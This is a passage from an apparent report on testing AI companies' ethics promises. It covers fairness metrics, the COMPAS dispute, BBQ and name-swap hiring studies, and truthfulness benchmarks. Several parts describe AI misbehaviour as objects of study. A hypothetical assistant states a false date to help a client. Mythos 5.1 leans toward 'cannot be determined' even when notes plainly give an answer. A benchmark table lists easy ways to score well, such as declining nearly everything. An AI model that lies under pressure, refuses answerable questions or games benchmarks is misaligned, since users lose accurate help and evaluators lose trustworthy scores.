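Researchers can test part of the claim about delay by showing people a voluntary measure and asking whether they still want a law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. The Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists. The experiments tested the effect of telling participants about voluntary environmental programmes,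 in which companies restrict their own conduct.

Fairly modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The result for activists and officials is notable because one might expect people with more experience of the subject to be harder to reassure.

According to Malhotra, in an article for Stanford GSB (2019), companies may exceed their legal duties to signal that they are solving the problem themselves, so that burdensome rules seem unnecessary. People who respond to this signal are not necessarily mistaken, because a law has less left to achieve if companies have already removed most of a problem. The danger is that people accept a modest measure as though it had done much more.

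Other experiments complicate this finding by showing that voluntary action does not always reduce support for regulation, even in consumer and environmental policy. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. The researchers hypothesized that corporate action could either weaken support for a law, by making the problem seem under control, or strengthen it, by drawing attention to the need for one. They found that company announcements could increase support, and that the effect depended on people's political orientation.

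These experiments concern forests, eggs and pollution, and their results apply only partly to AI. One worrying similarity is that Malhotra and colleagues found the largest effect when a whole industry joined, and nearly all the leading AI developers have published principles. But voters can picture a hen outside a cage much more easily than a "fair" language model. A vague AI principle might therefore reassure people less, or it might reassure them more because they will never see it fail. De Laat found that some AI companies have also publicly asked for regulation, which could increase support for it.

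The experiments are good evidence that voluntary rules can weaken support for law, but a poor guide to the size of the effect for AI. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show one random group of voters a proposed AI law, show another group the same law along with a real company pledge, and compare support. A third group could see the law with a pledge that an outside body checks. If support fell by the same amount in the second and third groups, people would be responding to the promise itself, largely regardless of whether anyone checked it.

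### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) is the best-known statement of the claim that principles cannot guide practice on their own. AI principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, where a short list of principles has influenced doctors and hospitals. Mittelstadt argues that medicine's principles work because of four things that AI development lacks.

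Doctors and patients broadly share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put another person's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Companies and their employees owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders, and the people a system affects may want something different from those who buy it.

Medicine has revised its professional standards over a long time, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Medicine now has detailed accounts of what a good doctor does. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines with different norms, and they may never learn how their decisions affected anyone.

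A doctor seldom reasons directly from "respect autonomy", because much of what the principle requires has already been worked out in hospital policies, ethics committees and earlier cases. In AI, someone has to turn "fairness" into a measurable requirement, and each step involves a choice that needs its own justification. Two teams could both endorse fairness but choose different requirements, and so build systems that treat the same applicant differently.

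**Legal and professional accountability.** A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose the licence to practise. A computing association can expel a member who breaches its code, but software engineers generally don't need a licence, so an expelled member can keep working as one.

An obvious objection is that medicine has commercial pressures too, since hospitals must balance their budgets and private companies develop many new treatments. Mittelstadt replies that both operate under strict regulation that protects patients' interests. This is a fair answer, but it makes the fourth difference much more important than the other three. If regulation is what protects patients, AI could perhaps manage without a long professional history, provided it were regulated in a similar way.

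The third difference has also narrowed since 2019. Microsoft's internal Standard sets out measurements and required steps for putting principles into practice, although Mittelstadt could object that Microsoft's teams choose their own targets. The comparison is also somewhat generous to medicine, since the Tuskegee study continued for decades despite the profession's established code of ethics. Mittelstadt accepts that medical standards have not prevented all such failures, but argues that they give people something to judge the failures against.

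Mittelstadt wants to keep principles. His proposals include independent ethical audits and licensing for developers of high-risk systems, starting with products such as police facial recognition. He would also apply ethics to companies and their business models, because a code for individual engineers puts the blame on people who often cannot refuse what their employer wants.

### Does a code change what developers do?

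McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, directly tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

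All the participants then read 11 workplace dilemmas in random order. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one dilemma, a developer could either download data to a personal hard drive to work at home or stay late at the office.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43%) and 21 of the 56 who had not (38%) were willing to write software that evaded a test.

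These groups are small enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect. In the professionals' answers to the Volkswagen dilemma, the 95% confidence interval for the code's effect runs from a 13 percentage point drop in willingness to cheat to a 24 point rise. McNamara and colleagues also measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

The comparison group had heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general statement of values. It did not compare a company that talks about ethics with one that doesn't. The fictional company also had no reviewer who could block a product and no penalty for breaking the code. The result therefore counts against just giving developers a document, but it is much weaker evidence against a framework with working reviews.

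This fits the wider research, most of which comes from outside AI. McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others in which a code had no significant effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations enforced them and built them into their culture. This finding probably applies to AI companies too, because engineers have the same reasons as other employees to notice which rules their managers enforce.

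An incidental finding by McNamara and colleagues suggests that a story about what happened to a real company may work better than a code, perhaps because it stays with people longer than a list of principles. When asked whether the dilemmas reminded them of the news, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them was willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. However, the researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

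### Pledges that staff and critics can quote back

People also use principles against the company that published them, a slower effect that an experiment lasting one sitting cannot capture. In August 2018, about 1,400 Google employees signed a letter about Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. They pointed out that the project had continued after Google published its AI principles that June, and concluded that "the Principles alone are not enough". Google later ended the project. In October 2018, it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked government certifications required for parts of the contract.

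These cases count against the view that principles are only decoration, but it is hard to know how much the principles contributed. Dragonfly also faced criticism from politicians and human rights groups, and the missing certifications alone might have kept Google out of the Pentagon contract. The employees who protested against Project Maven earlier that year had no published AI principles to quote, and Google still decided not to renew that contract.

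Relying on staff to hold a company to its principles can also harm those staff. Mittelstadt sees some hope in the protests at Google but notes that people who put the public interest before their employer's often suffer serious personal consequences. Another weakness is that the company can revise the principles its critics quote, as Google did in 2025.

### Political questions in technical form

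In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019) make a different criticism that would apply even if companies followed their principles. They studied seven prominent statements on ethical AI from December 2015 to May 2018 to see which problems and solutions the writers treated as common sense. One researcher coded the texts by hand, and the other two reviewed the themes.

In all seven, they found that the writers treated AI as an inevitable force and its ethical problems as something for experts, mostly technical ones, to solve through better design. The writers examined design decisions closely but largely didn't examine business decisions, and they hardly considered not building a system. The Toronto Declaration, which human rights groups drafted, came closest by suggesting that companies "should consider not deploying" a system if the risk of violating rights was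 too high. Axon, a maker of police equipment, announced an ethics board to guide its use of AI, but its chief executive made clear that the board could not veto products.

After researchers found that commercial facial recognition systems made more errors on people with darker skin, Microsoft worked to improve its system's accuracy across skin tones. Greene and colleagues quote the technologist Nabil Hassein, who asked whose interests would be served by systems "capable of reliably identifying Black people". For Hassein, a more accurate system could be a greater threat to communities that the police already watch closely. Measuring error rates cannot resolve his objection, because it is about who should have the power to identify whom.

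The evidence is limited as a criticism of companies because most of the seven statements came from coalitions, academics or campaigners. Only OpenAI and Axon were single organisations that developed AI. Google published its principles the month after the sample ended, and they listed applications it would not pursue. That list was a clear exception to the pattern until Google dropped it in February 2025.

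OpenAI's later writing fits the pattern better. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on the company's website and found "ethics" or a related word in only 16. The 2024 articles used "safe" and "safety" 687 times and "ethics" seven times. The article that mentioned ethics most often announced that OpenAI had appointed a compliance officer, and it used the word only in the title of his previous job at Uber. The words were more common in OpenAI's research publications, appearing in 31 of 180. These counts are what one would expect if OpenAI treats ethical questions as engineering problems, although vocabulary alone cannot prove that it does.

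Some critics have gone further and dismissed ethics itself as public relations. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, objects that this confuses moral philosophy with the boards and codes that companies label "ethics". Critics who confuse the two see ethics as a cover for bad behaviour, a rival to political action, or an academic distraction from practical problems. Bietti regards ethics as a way to examine whether policies and institutions, including self-regulation, are justified.

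Bietti's reply is persuasive against dismissing ethics wholesale, and it also strengthens Greene and colleagues' complaint. Hassein's question about whose interests a system serves is an ethical question, and a company that took ethics seriously would have to face it. Green (2021) similarly argues that the dispute is over what "ethics" involves and who gets to define it, since hardly anyone opposes being ethical.

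### Decoupling and symbolic ethics offices

These criticisms rest on an older idea from the study of organisations. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal policies and departments because people expect respectable organisations to have them. These policies can get in the way of daily work, so organisations maintain them for outsiders and let the work continue as before. This separation is called decoupling. The sociologist Lauren Edelman later applied similar ideas to American civil rights law, which was vague about what employers had to do. Many employers created anti-discrimination offices and procedures that showed they were paying attention, whether or not their treatment of workers changed.

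Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. A policy team may write principles in good faith while a product team works to a launch date, and there may be nobody whose job is to reconcile the two. The similarity between companies' principles is only weak evidence of decoupling. The theory explains it, since each company is meeting the same expectations, but real agreement about ethics would explain it too. Stronger evidence would have to come from comparing a company's policy with its work.

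Biddle and colleagues call an ethics office symbolic if it advertises ethical values but does not promote them. Their example is the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Google announced on 26 March 2019 to advise on its hardest questions under the AI principles. The council's members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year, and Google's research teams were free to ignore their advice. Google dissolved the council after nine days because of objections to its membership. Biddle and colleagues argue that its structure would have left it powerless regardless of who its members were.

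They borrow their definition of power from a theory of how departments influence one another. An office has power if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, would be hard to replace, and does work that is central to what other departments do. Closing such an office would cause serious disruption. Google could close its council without disturbing any product. By contrast, if a company's products cannot launch without an ethics office's approval, closing the office would at least force the company to change its launch process.

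This test is useful because outsiders can sometimes apply it, for instance when a company disbands an ethics team and its release schedule does not change. But an office can be powerful and still do little for ethics. Removing a review team that must sign every release would cause plenty of disruption, even if the team had approved every one. An outsider would also want to know what the office had changed or stopped.

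### How much a pledge tells an outsider

Outsiders usually cannot see inside a company, so they have to judge it partly by its public signals. Mittelstadt observes that signing an unenforceable code costs a company nothing and can quickly improve its reputation. A simple calculation shows how little outsiders can learn from such a signal.

Suppose that 30 of 100 AI firms have real controls, meaning internal rules that change what they build. All 30 publish an ethics pledge. Of the other 70 firms, 90% also publish one, because it takes little effort and customers expect it. Of the 93 firms with pledges, 30 have real controls, or 32%. Before reading a firm's pledge, the chance that it has real controls is 30%, so reading the pledge raises the estimate by two percentage points.

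Now suppose that a pledge counts only if the firm can back it with outside proof, which only 10% of the firms without real controls can obtain. All 30 firms with real controls obtain it, along with seven of the others. The chance that a firm with proof has real controls is then 30 out of 37, or 81%.

| | Firms with real controls | Firms without | Chance that a firm in this row has real controls |
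|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Firms with a pledge | 30 | 63 | 32% |
| Firms with a pledge and outside proof | 30 | 7 | 81% |

Let *p* be the share of firms with real controls and *f* the share of the other firms that can send the same signal. If every firm with real controls sends it, the chance that a firm sending the signal has real controls is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). For a given *p*, this chance depends only on *f*, which measures how easily a firm without real controls can imitate one that has them, and not on how sincere the wording is.

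The shares are invented, and some of the assumptions are generous. Small firms might have good controls but be unable to afford outside proof. If only half of the 30 well-controlled firms obtained it, a firm with proof would still have a 68% chance of having real controls. But 15 of the 78 firms without proof, or 19%, would also have real controls, so it would be unfair to treat every firm without proof as an ethics washer. The calculation also takes each firm's controls as fixed, so it leaves out any firm that improves because its staff hold it to its pledge.

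The result depends most on the quality of the proof. If half of the firms without real controls could obtain a certificate, the chance that a certified firm has real controls would fall from 81% to 46%. If 90% could, the certificate would be no better evidence than the pledge.

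## Testing a promise of fairness

Fairness was the most common promise in the company principles that de Laat compared, and researchers have developed formulas, called fairness metrics, to test for it. These compare a system's decisions or errors across groups of people, and anyone with the right data can calculate them. But the metrics often give conflicting results for the same system, so a company can pass one, fail another and report only the first.

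### Turning "unfair bias" into a number

Google's 2018 principles promised to "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias". To test this, someone has to specify the system, the decision it makes, the groups to compare, the metric, and the largest gap that still counts as fair. Suppose the system reads job applications and decides whether to shortlist each applicant for interview. The choice of groups alone can change the result. The system might shortlist men and women at equal rates but reject most people over 50. A company that compared only men and women would then truthfully report no gap.

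Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B. In group A 500 are qualified, and in group B 200 are. The tool shortlists 500 people from A, of whom 400 are qualified, and 200 from B, of whom 160 are qualified. Four common metrics use these counts.

| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Shortlisted ÷ all applicants | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% | No |
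| True-positive rate (TPR) | Qualified and shortlisted ÷ all qualified | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% | Yes |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Unqualified and shortlisted ÷ all unqualified | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% | No |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | Qualified and shortlisted ÷ all shortlisted | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% | Yes |

This tool's selection-rate ratio, the lower selection rate divided by the higher, is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group.

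The vendor could truthfully advertise that its tool finds qualified people equally well in both groups and that its shortlists are equally reliable for both. A critic could truthfully reply that the tool shortlists applicants from B less than half as often as those from A, and that unqualified applicants from A are four times as likely to get an interview as those from B.

The metrics also differ in how easy they are to check. An employer can compare selection rates across groups using its own records if it knows which group each applicant belongs to, and New York City's law on automated hiring tools relies on this comparison. To calculate precision, the employer also has to find out whether the shortlisted people could do the job. The true-positive and false-positive rates are much harder to calculate because they also depend on whether the rejected applicants could have done the job, which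 employers seldom find out.

### Why the tool cannot pass all four

The tool can produce these results without data on anyone's group. They follow from the difference in base rates, meaning the share of each group that is qualified.

Call the base rate *p*. In a group of *N* applicants, *Np* are qualified, and the tool shortlists TPR × *Np* of them. For every qualified person on the shortlist, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones. Multiplying these gives the number of unqualified people on the shortlist, and dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) unqualified applicants gives the false-positive rate:

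FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the difference comes from the base rate, *p*. The selection rate is *p* × TPR/PPV, so when the true-positive rate (TPR) and precision (PPV) are equal across groups, the ratio of selection rates equals the ratio of base rates, 0.2/0.5.

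The vendor could improve one metric by making another worse. If it raised B's false-positive rate to 20% and kept the true-positive rate at 80%, it would shortlist 160 unqualified people from B alongside the 160 qualified ones. Precision in B would fall to 50%, and the selection-rate ratio would still be only 0.64. To satisfy the four-fifths rule without changing A's results, it would have to shortlist 400 people from B, at least half of them unqualified. Or it could cut A's shortlist to 250 and reject at least half of A's qualified applicants.

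Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to prove that if base rates differ between two groups, a tool with equal precision in both cannot also have equal false-positive and false-negative rates. The false-negative rate is the share of qualified people the tool fails to shortlist, or 1 − TPR. The formula allows one useful exception, a tool that never shortlists an unqualified person, because its false-positive rate is zero in every group.

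Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

1. Scores mean the same thing in each group. If the tool gives some people in a group a 30% chance of being qualified, about 30% of them should be.
2. Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
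3. Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

No method can satisfy all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a method can nearly satisfy all three only if one of those exceptions nearly holds. The theorem applies to people who estimate probabilities as well as to software, so an employer can't avoid it by going back to human recruiters.

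### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers addressed a dispute over COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants.

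ProPublica cited COMPAS's error rates, which Chouldechova (2016), the first version of the same paper, reports. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low-risk. Northpointe cited precision, the share of defendants rated high-risk who went on to reoffend. The error rates and the overall reoffending rates (51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants) imply that precision was roughly 62% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

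The company and its critics could each cite a metric that supported their position. Given the base rates and roughly equal precision, some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable, but the theorem doesn't determine the size of each gap. If precision and the true-positive rate had both been equal across the two groups, the formula implies that the false-positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was nearly two, so the mathematics is only a partial defence of COMPAS.

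Chouldechova also worked out what the gap would mean under a simple sentencing policy in which everyone with a high-risk label gets the longer of two penalties. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the two racial groups is the gap in false-positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If a high-risk label added one year, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 80 days more on average than their white counterparts, even if the label were equally precise for both groups.

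The right metric therefore depends on what the decision does to people. A false positive harms a defendant who gets a longer sentence, but it benefits a job applicant who gets an undeserved interview. It could also benefit a defendant if the high-risk label brought extra support instead of punishment. In hiring, there is a strong case for equal true-positive rates, because qualified applicants whom the tool rejects have the clearest complaint. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for employment and admissions, where the law may require them, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

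All of this assumes that the outcome data are accurate. Recidivism data generally record new arrests, not new crimes, so if the police arrest one group more readily, its measured base rate is too high. The label "qualified" can also be wrong. Suppose the employer in the example required a degree that the job doesn't need, and another 200 people in group B could in fact do the work. The tool shortlisted only 200 people from B, so it found at most half of the 400 who were really qualified, not 80%. The same shortlist would then fail a metric it had seemed to pass.

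### Question-and-answer tests of language models

A general-purpose language model might both rank résumés and write bedtime stories, so there is no single decision to examine. Its developer may also know little about the people it affects. Researchers therefore construct test cases.

A standard test is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, which Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote by hand around documented stereotypes. In one item, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The short version doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is some form of "unknown". A longer version makes clear which of them is struggling. Each version also comes with the opposite question, who is good at maths, so that a general habit of naming the girl isn't mistaken for a stereotype about maths. BBQ has 58,492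 items from 325 templates, covering nine characteristics such as age, disability, race and religion, and some combinations of them.

For the short, ambiguous items, the bias score comes to:

(stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) ÷ all ambiguous items

Suppose a model is given 1,000 ambiguous items and answers "unknown" to 900. If 80 of the other answers fit the stereotype and 20 contradict it, the bias score is 6%. If they split 50–50, the score is zero, even though the model has made an unsupported judgement about somebody 100 times. A developer should therefore report accuracy alongside the bias score.

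In 2021 the best model that Parrish and colleagues tested got 77.8% of all items right, and about three quarters of its errors on ambiguous items followed the stereotype. Recent models have nearly eliminated that kind of error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 100% on ambiguous items, with a bias score of 0.03%. (Few other leading developers report BBQ results at all, according to Stanford HAI.)

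The remaining errors are mostly on the longer items, where the text gives the answer. Mythos 5.1 got 89.9% of these right, Claude Opus 5 got 82.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.4%. Mythos 5.1's bias score on these items was −0.91%. Anthropic explains that the model was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype than when it would contradict one. If a manager asks an assistant which of two employees missed a deadline, and the notes plainly name the older one, the manager needs an answer. Being too reluctant to give it is also a fault, though not the main one BBQ was designed to detect.

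Parrish and colleagues warn that a low score does not prove a model is unbiased. Each category uses a small number of templates, and the stereotypes come from the English-speaking United States, so *BharatBBQ* (2025) adapts the method to India. The test is also weaker now because its items have been public since 2021, and developers may have trained models on them, deliberately or not.

### Changing the name on a résumé

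Paired-name tests are closer to a real decision. They copy field experiments in which researchers send employers matched applications under different names. The researcher gives a language model the same résumé twice, changing only the name, and compares the answers. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, uses 320 first names across eight combinations of race and gender, and gives men and women of the same racial group the same surname so that only the first name signals gender.

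Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran one of the largest of these tests. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements in the United States and made four pairs of candidates for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. Each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Fourteen models then played a hiring manager who had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

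GPT-3.5, from 2023, approved only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, somewhat more than the 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues cite from a large field experiment with human employers. Of the thirteen models released since 2024, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Similarly, GPT-3.5 favoured men, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

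Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then brought some of them back. The pattern fits that explanation, but the study can't confirm the cause and includes only one model from 2023. They also conclude that a gap in either direction is unfair, which is surely right if the promise is to treat equally qualified applicants alike.

An average gap can hide many individual differences. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had a gap of 3.0 points, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of one. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found little or no average bias when models scored résumés against a clear job description. Yet one model, Nemotron, gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score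 of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

The result also depends on what the researcher asks for. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models for a salary estimate instead of an interview decision. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had each model answer both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. For every model in both roles, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. A test of interview decisions could therefore suggest that models now favour women, while a test of salary estimates suggests that they favour men.

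However, Keita and colleagues changed the descriptions as well as the names. The female versions used words such as "empathetic" and the male versions words such as "decisive", because people often describe women and men this way. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, they gave both versions the same descriptions and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Three models then gave the male version a significantly higher estimate in the recruiter role, but only one did in the expert role. Much of the original gap came from the wording. This should still concern employers, since real references and résumés contain such wording and a name-swap test alone would miss its effect.

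### From a test score to a product

Bias benchmarks are of limited use to outsiders because there is little good evidence that a high score on an easy-to-run test predicts fair treatment in real use. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared three artificial tests of bias about gender and occupation with three tests of the same bias based on things people might actually ask for: bedtime stories, user profiles and exercises for learners of English. Across seven models, they found no correspondence between the two kinds of test. A company that chose the model with the best benchmark score would therefore not reliably get the one that wrote the least stereotyped stories.

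Keita and colleagues cite two more recent studies, both from 2025, with similar findings. Sorokovikova and others found negligible bias in models' benchmark answers but pronounced bias in their advice on salary negotiations. Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic hiring details. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

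*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) examined methods that look for bias in a model's internal representations. On text constructed for the purpose, the methods scored a perfect 1.0, where guessing scores 0.5. On realistic text, they scored between 0.55 and 0.75. One explanation is that artificial tests make the relevant cue unusually obvious. A developer would therefore learn very little from running such a test on real documents and finding no bias.

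A product also contains more than a model. Anthropic ran BBQ without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a business normally adds and that can change the answers. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes a system that masks personal information in a résumé before any model reads it. Swapping names would show no bias in that system, even if the underlying model treated names differently. But the model might still respond to other clues, such as membership of a women's sports club. A recruiter who reads the ranked list can then add or remove bias.

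Suppose the hiring tool in the worked example treats every résumé the same regardless of the name. It would pass a paired-name test and still have a selection-rate ratio of 0.4, because a paired-name test compares applicants who differ only in name, while the four-fifths rule compares the people who actually apply. A vendor that cites a paired-name result has therefore not answered a complaint about selection rates.

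### Fairness and a company's other promises

Most frameworks promise fairness alongside privacy, safety and accuracy, but Stanford HAI's 2026 report collects experiments in which researchers could not improve all of these together. In one, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained models on four sets of face images and tried to improve one quality at a time. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that nobody can pick out an individual's data, reduced fairness and cut accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. Methods meant to improve fairness worked only on the most demographically unbalanced set of images, and they made the models less robust.

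Stronger privacy protection can also harm some institutions more than others. Wasif and colleagues (2025) studied institutions that train a shared model without exchanging their records. When the researchers strengthened privacy protection in a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, accuracy fell by 14.8 percentage points, and the harm was greater for hospitals with less data. Two encryption-based methods kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power, so in that case a company could avoid part of the conflict between privacy and fairness by paying for more computing.

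These were specialised systems, and the effects may not be the same size in a chatbot. But almost any company faces a simpler conflict between protecting privacy and testing for fairness. To calculate a selection-rate ratio by race, a company needs to know or guess each applicant's race. If it declines to collect this information, it protects applicants' privacy but can't tell them whether its tool treats racial groups equally.

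### What a company can show

A company can verify a fairness promise that names a metric and a use. The vendor in the example might promise that "among applicants for warehouse jobs in 2027, our tool will shortlist qualified men and qualified women at rates within five percentage points of each other." To check this, recruiters who don't know the tool's decisions would have to assess a random sample of applicants, including rejected ones. This is expensive but possible, and it could show that the promise is false.

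The sample would have to be large. With 500 qualified people in one group and 200 in the other, as in the example, the margin of error on a difference between two rates of 80% is about 6.6 percentage points either way. The vendor could therefore measure no gap even if the real gap were larger than the promise allows. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 3,000 qualified people in each group. Small customers will rarely have that many, so a vendor that reports "no significant difference" should also report how large a difference it could have detected.

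The vendor should also name its metric before it sees the results. Otherwise it can calculate all four, find the two that its tool passes, and advertise those. Publishing the underlying counts for each group would largely solve this problem, because outsiders could then calculate the other metrics.

No similar test exists for the claim "our AI is fair". For a general-purpose model, the claim covers every use a customer might invent, including uses the developer has never tested. Even for a single tool, the impossibility results mean that when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, the tool will always fail some reasonable fairness metric. A company could honestly say which metric it chose, why that metric suits the decision, and who does worse as a result. Microsoft could start by publishing the metrics and target gaps that its 2022 Standard already required teams to record.

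## Testing a promise of truthfulness

A company that promises a truthful model could mean at least four things: that the model answers questions correctly, declines questions it can't answer correctly, sticks to a document the user supplies, or avoids statements it internally represents as false. Researchers have built a test for each, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four meanings of "truthful"

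Suppose a court decided a case in 2019, and a lawyer asks an AI assistant for the year. An assistant that answers "2019" is correct. One that answers "I'm not sure" is not correct, but it hasn't misled the lawyer. If the lawyer supplies a memo that wrongly gives the year as 2018 and asks for a summary, a faithful summary will repeat the error. Now suppose the assistant answers "2019" whenever someone asks it neutrally, but writes "2018" in a letter because the earlier date would help the lawyer's client. This is a failure of honesty, because the assistant had the right answer and stated a different one.

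| Meaning | Test | What the test compares | An easy way to score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | SimpleQA | The model's answer with an answer key | Guess whenever unsure |
| Admitting ignorance | AA-Omniscience | False answers with other responses that are not fully correct | Decline nearly everything, which lowers the hallucination rate |
| Faithfulness to a source | HHEM leaderboard | A summary with the original article | Refuse the difficult articles |
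| Honesty | MASK | An answer under pressure with answers to neutral questions | Avoid giving a definite answer |

The best-known older test is TruthfulQA, from 2022, which measures how often a model repeats plausible misinformation. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) write that larger models at first scored worse on it because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, and that still larger models later scored better. They argue that developers often mistake tests like this for tests of honesty, although the scores mostly show how much a model knows.

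### Correct answers and admitted ignorance

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions with one answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. An AI grader compares each response with the answer key and marks it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that includes a wrong claim is marked incorrect even if the claim is hedged, as when a model correctly names the Dutch footballer who scored but adds that another may have scored too.

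AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, began with 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than giving a wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its two main scores as follows:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

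Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + declined)

Suppose two models each face the same 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 45 wrong, and declines 5. Model B gets 40 right and 15 wrong, and declines 45.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 40% |
| Share of attempted answers that are right | 50/95 = 53% | 40/55 = 73% |
| F-score, which SimpleQA uses to combine the two scores above | 51.3% | 51.6% |
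| Right minus wrong (Omniscience Index) | 5 | 25 |
| Hallucination rate | 45/50 = 90% | 15/60 = 25% |

Model A does better on accuracy, B does better on the Omniscience Index and the hallucination rate, and their F-scores are nearly the same. A gives 10 more right answers than B and 30 more wrong ones. That might be fine for someone who wants ideas and will check them all, but a pharmacist looking up a dose would much prefer B.

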